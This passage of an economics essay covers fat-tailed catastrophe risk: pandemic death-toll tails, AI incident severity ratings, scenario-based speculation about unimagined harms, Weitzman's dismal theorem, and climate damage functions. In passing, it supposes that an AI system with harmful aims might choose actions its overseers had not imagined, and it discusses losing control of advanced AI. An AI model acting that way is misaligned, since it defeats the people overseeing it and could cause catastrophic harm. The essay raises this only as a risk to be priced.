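Data on past pandemics are relevant to AI because an engineered pandemic is among the feared outcomes. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for almost 40% of the deaths, and without it the average drops to about 3 million.

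To allow for the limited number of people alive, Cirillo and Taleb used the transformation from their work on war. It yields what they call a shadow mean, the mean of the bounded distribution behind data that look unbounded. They set the limit H at the 2020 world population of 7.7 billion and the lower bound L well below it, and transformed each death toll Y:

Z = L − H × ln[(H − Y)/(H − L)]

The transformation barely changes the recorded tolls (the Black Death goes from 137.5 million to 138.7 million), but it moves the limit to infinity. The standard methods, which assume unbounded losses, then apply to the transformed losses, Z. Reversing the transformation after fitting the tail gave a finite mean for the original losses, Y.

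The fit used the 25 epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths and gave ξ = 1.62, or a tail index (α) of 0.62. The standard error of 0.52 implies a 95% interval for α of about 0.38 to 1.66. Cirillo and Taleb concede in a footnote that more data might show a finite mean, though they favor an infinite one. They also randomly altered every death toll by up to 20% and, in a separate test, deleted up to seven epidemics. The estimate of ξ stayed above 1 in all the altered datasets. This is good evidence that the result is not caused by errors in medieval records, but the estimate is still based on only 25 large epidemics.

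Their shadow mean for large epidemics is 20.1 million deaths, compared with a historical average of 13.9 million. For all epidemics, the figures are 7 million and 4.9 million. These corrections may be too small. The formula behind the 20.1 million uses the scale of a curve fitted to all 72 epidemics, but an average over the large ones should use the scale fitted to those alone. With that scale, the same formula gives about 57 million, and the mean for all epidemics rises to about 20 million.

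Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, disputes that epidemic death tolls follow a power law. A lognormal distribution, whose mean is finite, fits the same 72 epidemics well. Corral simulated data from it and got the same patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had read as signs of an infinite mean. The estimated tail index also keeps rising with the threshold, as it would for a lognormal. The power law is competitive with the lognormal only for the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than 350,000 deaths.

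Corral is right that the data cannot settle which curve is correct. But the lognormal doesn't support using the historical average either. With the parameters Corral reports, and no epidemic killing more than 7.7 billion people, its mean is about 14 million deaths, almost three times the average on record. The two sides disagree about whether the mean exists without that limit, but both curves imply that average losses so far have been lower than we should expect.

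| Losses | Data | Method | Tail index | Infinite mean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank operations (Moscadelli) | 47,000 losses, 89 banks | Generalized Pareto | 0.7 to 1.2 | In six of eight lines, two or three significantly |
| Cyber (Chen and Wang) | Not given | Not given | 0.6 to 0.7 | Yes, but no interval given |
| Epidemics (Cirillo and Taleb) | 72 epidemics, 25 in the tail | Generalized Pareto on transformed data | 0.62 (0.38 to 1.66) | Probably, before the population limit |
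| Epidemics (Corral) | The same 72 | Lognormal | None | No |

Some features of a fat tail are easier to estimate than the mean. In their paper on banks, Cirillo and Taleb halved the assumed maximum loss in corporate finance from 100 billion to 50 billion. The 99th percentile, the loss that only 1% of losses exceed, hardly changed, but the average of the losses beyond it fell by 13%. A regulator can therefore use data to learn a good deal about how often losses exceed a moderately high threshold, but much less about the average size of those losses.

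### What AI incident records can show

There is no record of AI losses in dollars comparable to the banks' data. The closest substitute is the AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which rates the severity of reported incidents. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyzed 1,498 incidents from the tracker in September 2026. Raters score each incident from 0 to 5 on ten types of harm, such as physical, financial or environmental. For each type, they give separate scores for direct harm, indirect harm, and harm they inferred from the description.

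The study measures concentration with versions of the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. Environmental harm scored highest, at 0.461, followed by infrastructure, property, physical harm and harm to democracy. Malicious content scored lowest, at 0.359. Readers could easily take the high environmental score to mean that a few disasters cause most of the environmental harm, as they would under a fat tail.

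For each type of harm, Giudici and colleagues counted how many incidents received each rating from 1 to 5, and the index measures how unequal those five counts are. If every incident had the same rating, the index would be 0.462, almost exactly the environmental score. Environmental harm is "concentrated" because nearly all its incidents share one rating, which is a low one according to a separate measure in the study. Malicious content has the lowest concentration partly because more of its incidents reach the higher ratings. Giudici and colleagues caution that a high index does not by itself mean greater severity, though they suggest it may help identify harms that need attention.

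Severity ratings show that the most serious cases are a small minority of those reported. In the direct financial category, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and only ten are rated 5. But the ratings only rank incidents, and estimating a tail index requires knowing how much larger losses are at one level than at the next. Suppose that a tenth of the incidents rated 4 or higher are rated 5. If the smallest loss at level 5 is ten times the smallest at level 4, the tail index between the two levels is 1. If it is 100 times as large, the index is 0.5, and if it is three times as large, the index is about 2. A tail has a finite mean only if its index is above 1, so the same counts are consistent with either a finite or an infinite mean.

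The top rating also has no upper limit. Losses of $1 billion and $1 trillion could both receive a 5, although the difference between them might determine the mean. Recording even rough dollar ranges for the worst incidents would help more than refining the lower ratings.

Without such data, the way a harm spreads can still indicate something about its tail. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) notes that the growth rate of an epidemic can have a thin tail while the number of deaths has a fat one, because growth compounds. Self-spreading malware might behave similarly. Suppose a program doubles the number of infected computers every hour, and defenders have a 50% chance of stopping it each hour. An outbreak twice as large is then half as likely, which gives a tail index of 1, as in the St. Petersburg game. If the hourly chance of stopping it is 60%, the index is about 1.3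 and the mean is finite. At 40%, the index is about 0.7, and only the number of computers in the world limits the mean. We could therefore learn more about the tail by measuring how fast defenders respond than by counting a few more small outbreaks.

### Harms that nobody has imagined

This kind of reasoning requires someone to have thought of the harm. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues argue that this requirement is the main obstacle for advanced AI. Regulators assessing a new drug may not know how likely it is to damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and what it costs. With AI, nobody has yet identified some of the possible harms. This problem goes beyond ambiguity, where the events are known and only their probabilities are in doubt. A probability distribution covers only a specified set of outcomes, so it leaves out any that nobody has thought to include.

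The paper divides catastrophes into three classes: those that have happened, those that people have imagined but that have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. Over time, events move only toward the first class. An analyst who relies on history considers only that class, and may also assume that the worst event so far is the worst possible, an error Taleb named the Lucretius problem.

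Each class has its own loss process. Value changes over time through a steady trend and small random fluctuations, and catastrophes subtract sudden amounts from it:

X(t) = trend + fluctuations − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N)

The part in brackets is the compound sum of a frequency-severity model in which catastrophes arrive at random at a constant average rate, λ. The expected catastrophic loss per year is therefore λ times the mean of Z. Processes of this type can be added together, so total risk is the sum of the three classes. Carpenter and colleagues estimate the first two and leave out the third.

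They propose pairing scenario writers with insurance underwriters to move events from the third class to the second. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and the underwriters estimate its probability and cost. The agency adds the result to its estimate of total risk, publishes both, and commissions another story. The model is an exercise the US Treasury runs under its terrorism insurance program. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and insurers estimate what they would owe for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. Carpenter and colleagues sketch an AI equivalent in which a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 riders on the New York subway.

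They want the two groups to stay separate so that underwriters can give a frightening story a very low probability. If the underwriters are themselves too anxious, one exaggerated estimate could push the total past the point at which a regulator would ban or delay a technology. This is most likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute the exaggerated one.

The paper's first result concerns an analyst who does not use the process but notices a fraction π of the imagined risks anyway. That analyst underestimates the expected loss from each risk by

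(1 − π) × λ × mean severity

Suppose a scenario has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $50 billion, for an expected loss of $500 million a year. An analyst with π = 0.2 would count only $100 million of it. Carpenter and colleagues show that such an analyst also underestimates how much losses vary. They find that speculation helps most in the early rounds, and less if other analysts would soon have thought of the same dangers. In their analysis, speculation should stop once another round would cost more than its expected benefit. If new kinds of threat keep appearing, that point might never come.

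These results are weaker than they may look because they compare one analyst's estimate with another's, not with the true risk, and assume that the underwriters' errors about losses cancel out on average. Under that assumption, the first result shows little more than that a sum is too small if terms are missing. The proofs also require the mean loss to be finite and the moment generating function to exist. Distributions with fat tails by Weitzman's definition fail the second condition, so the proofs exclude the distributions that make catastrophes hard to price, although the paper suggests that the framework can handle extreme losses.

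Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The model treats attacks as independent, but real ones may come in clusters after someone discovers a new weakness. Writers may keep producing variations on familiar stories. An analyst who has worked through many scenarios may become overconfident about what is left. An AI system with harmful aims might choose actions that its overseers had not imagined. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret, although this makes them harder to share and check.

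A longer list of scenarios still helps regulators prepare for dangers they would otherwise overlook, and a detailed story can show where someone could have intervened. But a reliable expected loss also requires reliable probabilities, which the terrorism exercise does not address. The Treasury tells insurers to assume that the bomb has gone off and estimate what it would cost them, without asking how likely the attack is.

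## When fat tails make the expected loss of welfare infinite

The expected losses so far have all been in dollars, which give a family's last $1,000 the same weight as $1,000 from a large fortune. Economists who study catastrophes usually convert consumption into welfare before they average over outcomes. The most common formula is

U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1−η)

where C is consumption and η is relative risk aversion. Marginal utility, the welfare gained from one more unit of consumption, is then C^(−η). With η = 2, a typical value, halving someone's consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much to them. Cutting it to 1% makes an extra unit worth 10,000 times as much.

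For ordinary accidents, dollar losses track welfare losses closely, because losing 0.1% of consumption raises marginal utility by only 0.2%. But losing 90% of consumption reduces welfare ten times as much as the dollar figure would suggest, and losing 99% reduces it 100 times as much. This factor grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman proved that this property, combined with a shortage of data on extreme events, can make expected marginal utility infinite, a result he named the dismal theorem.

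### From an unknown spread to an infinite average

The model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Present consumption is 1. Future consumption, after any damage from climate change, is C, and its growth is Y = ln C. Growth of −4.6 would leave people with 1% of what they have now. Weitzman asks how much consumption people would give up today for one extra unit guaranteed in the future. Leaving aside impatience, the answer is expected marginal utility:

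E(C^(−η)) = E(e^(−ηY))

Suppose that growth follows a normal distribution, the bell curve, with a known mean μ and a known spread (standard deviation) s. The average is then finite:

E(e^(−ηY)) = exp(−ημ + ½η²s²)

With η = 2 and mean growth of zero, this is 1.08 if s is 0.2, 7.4 if s is 1, and about 66 million if s is 3. Even a small chance of a very wide spread could therefore dominate the result.

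In reality nobody knows the spread, and people have to infer it from a finite number of observations, n. Weitzman (2007), in *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life*, works through this case in detail. The analyst starts with no preference for any particular scale of s, updates on the data by Bayes' rule, and averages over all the spreads that remain possible. The prediction for growth is then no longer normal. It follows a Student-t distribution, whose density is proportional to

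[1 + (y − μ)²/(nv)]^(−(n+1)/2)

where v is the variance of the observed growth rates. With plenty of data, this curve looks almost the same as the normal curve near the middle. Far below the mean, however, its probability falls only as a power law with tail index n.

With ten observations, an estimated spread of 0.2 and mean growth of zero, the Student-t curve gives a fall to 1% of present consumption a probability of about one in 4 billion, while a normal curve with the same spread gives it less than one in 10¹¹⁶. Under the Student-t curve, a fall to 0.1% is only about 55 times as rare as a fall to 1%, but with η = 2 it makes an extra unit of consumption 100 times as valuable. Further down the tail, each tenfold drop in consumption reduces the probability by less. A fall to a hundred-billionth of present consumption is only 2.6 times as rare as a fall to a ten-billionth, but it again makes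 an extra unit 100 times as valuable. Each further tenfold drop therefore adds more to the expected value of an extra unit than the one before, so the total is infinite.

More data delay the problem but don't remove it. With 50 observations, the layers start to grow only when consumption is around a hundred-billionth of its present level. In general, marginal utility rises exponentially with the size of the fall in Y, while the probability of the fall declines as a power of that size, and an exponential eventually outgrows any power.

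Weitzman's general proof extends this argument beyond the bell curve to almost any distribution whose scale is unknown, including one that rules out losses beyond a certain size once the scale is given. If the scale is s, a shock z units below the mean multiplies marginal utility by e^(ηsz). After any finite number of observations, the probability that s is very large falls only as a power of s. The proof also works for any utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above some positive number.

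### A floor under consumption

Weitzman does not suggest that society should spend everything it has on preventing climate change. To get a finite answer, he puts a floor, D, under consumption and treats reaching it as death. To choose D, he borrows from the value of a statistical life (VSL), the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death. His "VSL-like parameter" λ is the corresponding price for civilization, or even for life on Earth. (It has nothing to do with the rate of catastrophes that Carpenter and colleagues denote by the same letter.)

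Suppose a person would accept a one-in-1,000 risk of death in return for extra consumption worth 10% of a year's total. The price λ is then 0.1 divided by 0.001, or 100 years of consumption. At that price, the welfare from the extra consumption exactly offsets the expected welfare loss from death. If we set the welfare of a dead person at zero, the condition is

λ × U′(1) = U(1)

where U′(1) is marginal utility at present consumption. Solving it for the floor gives

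D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η−1))

With η = 2, this simplifies to D = 1/(1 + λ). If λ is 100, roughly the figure for an individual life, the floor is about 1% of present consumption. Weitzman thinks the figure for civilization is presumably much higher, and if λ is 1,000, the floor is about 0.1%.

The same utility function gives the share of consumption people would pay to remove a probability q of catastrophe. With η = 2, that share is qλ/(1 + qλ). In Weitzman's example, λ is 1,000 and q is 0.5%, so the share is 83%. The table adds a lower and a higher price.

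| Price λ | Floor D | Marginal utility at the floor | Payment to remove a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | about 10,000 | 33% of consumption |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 1 million | 83% of consumption |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | about 100 million | 98% of consumption |

Expected-loss pricing would multiply the probability by the price, giving half a year's consumption in the first row, five years' in the second and 50 years' in the third. The utility function keeps the payment below 100% of consumption because each further cut in consumption lowers welfare by more than the last.

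Under the formal version of the dismal theorem, expected marginal utility grows without limit as λ does, for any fixed number of observations. But for any fixed λ, enough data bring the estimate to its true value. In practice, the result therefore depends on whether the data are plentiful relative to λ. In the example with ten observations and a spread of 0.2, an analyst can safely ignore λ, because outcomes at the floor add less than 0.00001 to expected marginal utility whether λ is 100 or 1,000. With three observations and a spread of 0.5, λ determines the answer, because those outcomes add about 14 when λ is 100 and about 410 when it is 1,000.

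Weitzman places climate change in the second situation. Asteroids are different because astronomers know a good deal about their orbits and how often they have hit the Earth. Genetically modified crops are different because natural selection has already acted on countless mutations, which is a reason to doubt that modified plants would overrun wild ones. Weitzman sees no comparable evidence that the effects of adding so much greenhouse gas so quickly would be limited. He concludes that analysts who leave out the extreme tail should have to explain why it does not matter. He also concludes that the size of λ may matter more than the discount rate, which was the subject of most of the debate at the time.

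### When the tail changes the decision

Nordhaus, who built the best-known economic model of climate change, agrees in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that extreme events deserve attention, but argues that the theorem applies only under special conditions. He distinguishes three cases. Under tail irrelevance, extreme events make little or no difference to the decision. Under weak tail dominance, they matter a great deal, but the best decision converges as the analyst includes rarer and rarer events. Under strong tail dominance, the best decision does not converge.

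Suppose a city planning for the worst earthquake in 100 years decides to keep buildings 100 meters from a fault. It then repeats the analysis for the worst earthquake in 1,000 years, 10,000 years and so on. The tail is irrelevant if the best distance barely changes, but there is no best distance if the answer keeps rising, from 200 meters to 400 to 1,000 and beyond.

Weak dominance is enough to make the tail important. Quiggin (2018), in *why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes about half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes that the official climate reports call "extremely unlikely," meaning a probability of at most 5%. Quiggin notes that most risks people insure against, such as car crashes, are extremely unlikely by that definition.

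To find where strong dominance begins, Nordhaus assumes that the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to c^k. A smaller k means a fatter tail. Multiplying the density by utility gives c^(k+1−η), and multiplying it by marginal utility gives c^(k−η). The area under a power of c near zero is finite only if the exponent is above −1, so

expected utility is finite if k > η − 2

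expected marginal utility is finite if k > η − 1

Expected utility and expected marginal utility are both finite with k = 2 and η = 2.5, and both infinite with k = 1 and η = 3.5. With k = 1 and η = 2.5, expected utility is finite but expected marginal utility is infinite. The expected loss of welfare is then finite, yet people would place unlimited value on a guaranteed extra unit of consumption, because they would still have it in the states where they had almost nothing else.

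These conditions look much milder than Weitzman's, in which the average is infinite for any positive degree of risk aversion, η. Both tails are fat in some sense, but Nordhaus gives a power-law tail to the level of consumption, while Weitzman gives one to its logarithm. With k = 2 in Nordhaus's tail, each tenfold fall in consumption is 1,000 times as rare as the last, which more than offsets a hundredfold rise in marginal utility. In Weitzman's tail, the corresponding factor shrinks toward 1 as consumption falls, so it eventually becomes too small to offset the rise in marginal utility.

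Nordhaus then looks for evidence in economic history, using output data for every ten-year period in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per person fell by more than half in 1.1% of these periods, mostly because of wars and swings in commodity prices. He estimated a power-law exponent of 4.2 for declines above 15% and 2.4 for those above 70%, with a margin of 0.75. He takes k = 3 as an example and concludes that expected marginal utility would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally find.

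The data are less reassuring than that. Nordhaus estimated the exponents from cumulative probabilities, which makes them equal to k + 1, so an exponent of 3 gives an infinite result when η is 3. For the worst disasters, an η of about 2.4 is enough. Both values fall within the range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck gives as usual for η. Nordhaus also concedes that his margins of error are too narrow, because the ten-year periods overlap, and that the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. National collapses may be a poor guide to a global one, since a collapsing country can still trade with its neighbors and receive aid.

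Nordhaus's stronger objection is that the dismal theorem leaves out policy. Weitzman calculates how bad the future might be, but whether a measure is worth its cost depends on how much it would improve that future. Suppose an asteroid impact could be bad enough to make expected utility infinitely negative, but nothing anyone can do would prevent the worst impacts. The tail would then dominate expected utility but have no bearing on which policy to choose.

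Nordhaus also objects to the assumption that utility has no lower limit. Without one, people should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even when the probability of impact is one in 10 to the millionth power. No society behaves this way. He would treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, much as health economists put a finite value on preventing a death.

Nordhaus also challenges the temperature estimates. Weitzman had averaged the upper 5% limits of 22 climate studies. Nordhaus argues that separate studies contain separate evidence, so combining them properly gives a narrower range than averaging their limits. From 400,000 years of ice-core data, he derives an upper limit of about 12°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide, which he considers enough to rule out strong dominance. Weitzman had already answered this kind of argument in 2009. He wrote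 that even if physics limited the temperature, nobody knows how much harm very high temperatures would do, and that this uncertainty alone makes the loss of welfare practically unlimited. The argument therefore depends on the damage function, the formula that converts warming into lost output.

### What a cap on marginal utility changes

Pindyck accepts that climate risks may have fat tails but rejects infinite marginal utility. He argues that very low consumption usually means death, so the value of an extra unit of consumption should be very large but finite, perhaps some multiple of the value of a statistical life.

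Pindyck's example uses the two temperature curves described earlier. They give nearly the same chance of 4.5°C of warming, but the chance of 20°C is 0.0045% under the thin-tailed curve and 1.7% under the fat-tailed one. He assumes that warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its original level, so 10°C destroys 91% of it. With η = 2, marginal utility is (1 + T)². Its expected value is 13 under the thin-tailed curve and infinite under the fat-tailed one.

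Pindyck then caps marginal utility so that it stops rising beyond some temperature. Both averages become finite, and for caps below almost 10°C the thin-tailed curve gives the larger one because it makes moderate warming more likely. For example, the probability of at least 3°C of warming is 22% with the thin tail and 16% with the fat one. The table applies Pindyck's formulas to several caps. Its highest temperatures are the points at which his formula leaves 1% or 0.1% of consumption, not forecasts.

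| Marginal utility stops rising at | Consumption left | Expected marginal utility, thin tail | Expected marginal utility, fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 17% | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 9% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 5% | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 100°C | 1% | 13.0 | 63 |
| 1,000°C | 0.1% | 13.0 | 298 |
| No cap | 0% | 13.0 | infinite |

Pindyck concludes that a significant probability of catastrophe and a large enough benefit from preventing it are enough to justify insurance, even without a fat tail, and that a fat tail does not always justify spending more. He adds that climate change competes for money with other threats, such as nuclear terrorism and engineered viruses. If people would pay 10% of output to prevent each of 12 potential catastrophes on its own, preventing them all would take 120% of output, so the amount they would pay for any one of them has to fall.

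Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, replies that infinity was always a "side show." A cap removes it, but the result then depends on where the analyst sets the cap. The last column of the table supports this. The rows for 1% and 0.1% of consumption correspond to Weitzman's floors for λ = 100 and λ = 1,000. Moving from the first to the second raises the fat-tailed average almost fivefold, while the thin-tailed average stays at 13.

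Weitzman offers a rough calculation to show how loose a cap based on the value of a statistical life would be. Americans value a statistical life at about $10 million, or 200 years of average income. If greenhouse gases reached 800 parts per million, his fat-tailed curve would give a one-in-20 chance of 10°C of warming. If that much warming would kill everyone, each person would pay about ten years' income to avoid that risk. The figure should be lower because the disaster is far off, and higher, perhaps considerably, because all of humanity would die. He admits that the calculation has serious flaws and offers it as evidence that nobody knows how to set the cap.

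Weitzman also argues that when a policymaker averages over the two kinds of tail, the more alarming one contributes most of the result, even if the policymaker has equal confidence in both. A policymaker who gives each curve in the table a 50% chance of being right would calculate an expected marginal utility of 38 with the floor at 1% of consumption, and 156 with the floor at 0.1%. Both are far above 13.

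Pindyck and Weitzman agree on the mathematics. Pindyck is right that an infinite willingness to pay comes from the utility function and disappears once marginal utility has a limit, but Weitzman is right that the resulting finite figure may be no more trustworthy than that limit. Pindyck's point matters more when the limit is set at a moderate loss, because the shape of the tail then has little effect. Weitzman's point matters more if the possible losses include the end of civilization.

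### Cutting emissions and saving for the worst

Millner (2013), in *On welfare frameworks and catastrophic climate risks*, sorts criticisms of the theorem into three groups: it may be irrelevant to the costs and benefits of climate policy, the tails may not be fat, and the utility function behaves implausibly. He finds the first two formally valid. Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, summarize two of Millner's results: the theorem no longer holds once the model allows people to cut emissions, and it fails for some utility functions outside the standard form. One such function adds a small constant to consumption, which keeps marginal utility finite even when consumption is zero.

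Anthoff and Tol also describe a result by Horowitz and Lange (2014), who let people respond by changing how much they save and invest. These responses prevent the economy from collapsing, so the infinite result disappears. To see why, suppose people can set aside 1% of present consumption and be certain of having it later. The first guaranteed unit has infinite value, but once the full 1% is stored, consumption cannot fall below 1% of today's level, and with η = 2 an extra unit is never worth more than 10,000 times what it is worth today.

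This is a good objection to reading Weitzman's infinity as a price that anyone would pay, but it only works if some form of saving survives every disaster. A grain reserve might survive a financial collapse or a drought, but people can't be certain that the reserve, let alone anyone to use it, would survive a catastrophe that destroys institutions.

### Testing the theorem on climate models

Anthoff and Tol looked for the theorem's effects in three models that the US government had used to set its social cost of carbon, the monetary damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. They restate the theorem as the claim that the tail index of the social cost of carbon is below 1. To estimate the index, they ran each model 100,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs, then applied the Hill estimator and several alternatives to the highest results.

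In two of the models, DICE and PAGE, the index was well above 2, so the average exists. In the third, FUND, whether it exists depended on the annual rate at which the model discounts future welfare. With η = 1, the Hill estimate was 0.54 at a rate of 0.1%, 0.62 at 1% and 3.5 at 3%. A high rate gives little weight to the distant future, where the most extreme damage occurs. At 1%, the estimate was below 1 only when the researchers used about the most extreme 0.5% of results or fewer.

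The thin tails in DICE and PAGE are weak evidence against the theorem. PAGE draws its uncertain inputs from distributions with fixed upper and lower limits, so it can't produce an unlimited loss. DICE takes damage as a percentage of consumption, which makes it hard for consumption to reach zero. FUND subtracts damage from consumption, so a large enough loss can reduce consumption to zero. The test therefore shows which modeling choices lead to a fat tail, but not which of them describe the world. Weitzman had warned that most simulation runs miss the worst outcomes, so no one can rely on a model's average unless the model includes losses of 99% or more and is run often enough to reach them.

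Anthoff and Tol also analyzed 2,786 published estimates of the social cost of carbon from 148 papers, which draw on many more models. They could not reject the theorem with these data. The published version of *Testing the Dismal Theorem* (2022) describes the result as "qualified support."

### What carries over to AI

Weitzman and Nordhaus both include AI among the other catastrophes that might raise the same problem, Weitzman as "runaway computer systems" and Nordhaus as "robotic enslavement." By Weitzman's criteria, losing control of advanced AI would be a strong candidate, because there is no record of earlier cases, as there is for asteroids, and no known principle that would stop the damage short of everyone's death.

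But extinction, unlike ever-higher temperatures, is a single state that cannot get any worse, so it doesn't need a fat tail to make the expected loss of welfare infinite. In the standard utility function with η above 1, zero consumption has a utility of minus infinity, so any chance of extinction, however small, is enough, regardless of how smaller losses are distributed. As with an infinite loss in dollars, a regulator could not use this result to rank safety measures that leave some risk of extinction.

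Giving extinction a finite price solves this problem. With Weitzman's utility function and η = 2, people would pay 9% of their consumption to reduce the probability of extinction from 1% to 0.9% if λ is 100, and 50% if λ is 1,000. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so better evidence about AI systems would not settle which figure to use. When the probability is tiny, the payment rises almost in proportion to λ. To remove a one-in-a-million risk, people would give up about 0.01% of consumption if λ is 100 and 0.1% if λ is 1,000.

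Savings would not help if nobody survived to use them. Nordhaus's point about policy still applies. A safety measure is valuable only to the extent that it reduces the risk, so regulators need to know how well it works as well as how bad extinction would be.

Weitzman bases his lower figure for λ on what individuals accept for small risks to their own lives, and thinks it may be much too low for civilization. The price of an individual life does not include the people who would never be born, or the loss of everything that survivors normally carry on. Méjean notes in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* that the literature has largely ignored how to value changes in population, even for climate catastrophes. Two analysts could therefore agree on the probability of extinction, η and the effect of every safety measure, and still disagree about the price by a factor of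 ten or more.

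## Turning physical damage into money: the climate experience

Climate economists have spent more than 30 years pricing damage that lies mostly in the future. Nordhaus's DICE model dates from around 1990, and governments have used it to decide how much a cut in emissions is worth. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the latest version, DICE-2023, which projects economic output, the resulting emissions, and the warming they cause. A damage function then converts the warming into lost output, which leaves less to consume or invest.

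### From a degree of warming to a price per ton

The damage function in DICE-2023 is quadratic:

share of output lost = ψ₁T + ψ₂T²

where T is warming in °C since 1765. The published losses are 3.1% of output at 3°C and 7.0% at 4.5°C. They correspond to a ψ₁ of zero and a ψ₂ of about 0.0035, so doubling the warming quadruples the loss.

Only about half of the 3.1% comes from a survey of damage studies, which gives 1.6%. Barrage and Nordhaus add 1% for tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, and 0.5% as their own allowance for effects that the studies leave out.

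Regulators mainly use the model to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues, 2025) explains the usual method. Analysts run the model once with expected emissions and once with a small amount added in a single year. They convert all later damage in each run to its present value, then divide the difference between the two values by the number of extra tons.

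The result depends on the slope of the damage function. In DICE-2023, damage at 3°C of warming rises by about 2.1% of output per additional degree. Suppose that world output is $100 trillion a year, that warming stays at 3°C, and that one extra ton permanently raises the temperature by half a trillionth of a degree. That ton does about $1 of damage every year. The present value of that damage is about $20 at a discount rate of 5%, $50 at 2% and $100 at 1%.

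The full model behaves similarly. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate a social cost of $66 a ton for 2020 if current policies continue. With a constant discount rate, they get $32 at 5% and $485 at 1%. In *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, Rennert and colleagues (2022) changed one part of the calculation at a time, starting with the 2016 version of DICE, which gave $44. New climate and economic projections and a 3% discount rate raised this to $59, and new damage functions raised it to $80. Most of the remaining increase, to $185, came from lowering the discount rate to 2%.

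### What the curve predicts at high temperatures

A quadratic damage curve is easy to work with and makes damage rise faster than temperature. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, notes that nobody has proposed a deeper scientific reason for curves like this. Barrage and Nordhaus calibrated theirs to estimates for warming of up to 4°C and warn that it is not well suited to higher temperatures, where there is very little evidence. In their projection of current policies, warming reaches 3.6°C by 2100 and emissions continue, so the model is likely to apply the curve above 4°C.

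At 10°C of warming, the estimated loss depends on the choice of damage curve. Pindyck reports that the 2008 version of DICE predicts a 19% loss of output, compared with 91% under the function in his example above. With relative risk aversion (η) of 2, the 91% loss reduces welfare about 42 times as much as the 19% loss. Pindyck's function is only an illustration, since it also implies that 1°C of warming would halve consumption.

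Weitzman finds the 19% unconvincing. If output grows by 2% a year for two centuries, it ends up at about 55 times today's level. Losing 19% of that leaves it at 44 times today's level, as if growth had averaged 1.9%. With damage this mild, even a fat-tailed temperature distribution adds little to the expected loss. Weitzman acknowledges that Nordhaus never meant the formula for such temperatures.

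In 2012 Weitzman proposed a steeper function, which adds one term to the 2008 DICE formula:

share of output lost = 1 − 1/[1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754]

The first term in T is the DICE term. The second is tiny at low temperatures but dominates above about 4°C. The table compares the four functions. At 6°C and 10°C, it applies the DICE formulas beyond the range their builders intended.

| Warming | DICE 2008 | DICE-2023 | Weitzman's steeper function | Pindyck's example |
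|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 67% |
| 4°C | 3.7% | 5.5% | 8.9% | 80% |
| 6°C | 8% | 12% | 50% | 86% |
| 10°C | 19% | 35% | 97% | 91% |

At 2°C of warming, the losses from Weitzman's damage function and the 2008 DICE function differ by about 0.05 percentage points, which is far too little for economic data to show which function is right. At 6°C, Weitzman's function gives a loss about six times as large as the DICE function does.

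This difference has a large effect on the expected loss. In one of Weitzman's fat-tailed examples, doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has a 6% chance of causing at least 6°C of warming. Those outcomes alone add about 1% of output to the expected loss with the 2008 DICE function and about 5% with the steeper one. The steeper function is no better supported at high temperatures, because its 50% loss at 6°C is a guess.

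Modelers also disagree within the range where they have data. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* compares a damage function from Nordhaus with one from a 2017 survey by Howard and Sterner. The Howard and Sterner function makes the social cost of carbon slightly more than three times as high, whatever the discount rate or future temperature. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the curvature of the damage function as one of the most important influences on the best carbon tax.

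### Learning from hot and cold years

Since about 2010, economists have increasingly tried to estimate climate damage from the economic effects of past weather. In the most influential of these studies, published in 2015, Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel compared each country's economic growth in warmer and cooler years, controlling for lasting differences between countries. Growth was highest at an average temperature of about 13°C and lower at colder and hotter temperatures. They then assumed that each year of a permanently warmer climate would affect growth as a single warm year does, and projected that unchecked warming would make average income 23% lower in 2100 than it would be without warming.

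Much of that loss depends on whether heat reduces the level of output or its growth rate. Suppose we measure one hot year and find that it lowers growth by half a percentage point, which is consistent with either effect. If the economy catches up the next year, a permanently hot climate leaves output about 0.5% below its normal path. If it never catches up, output falls further behind every year and is about 31% below that path after 75 years.

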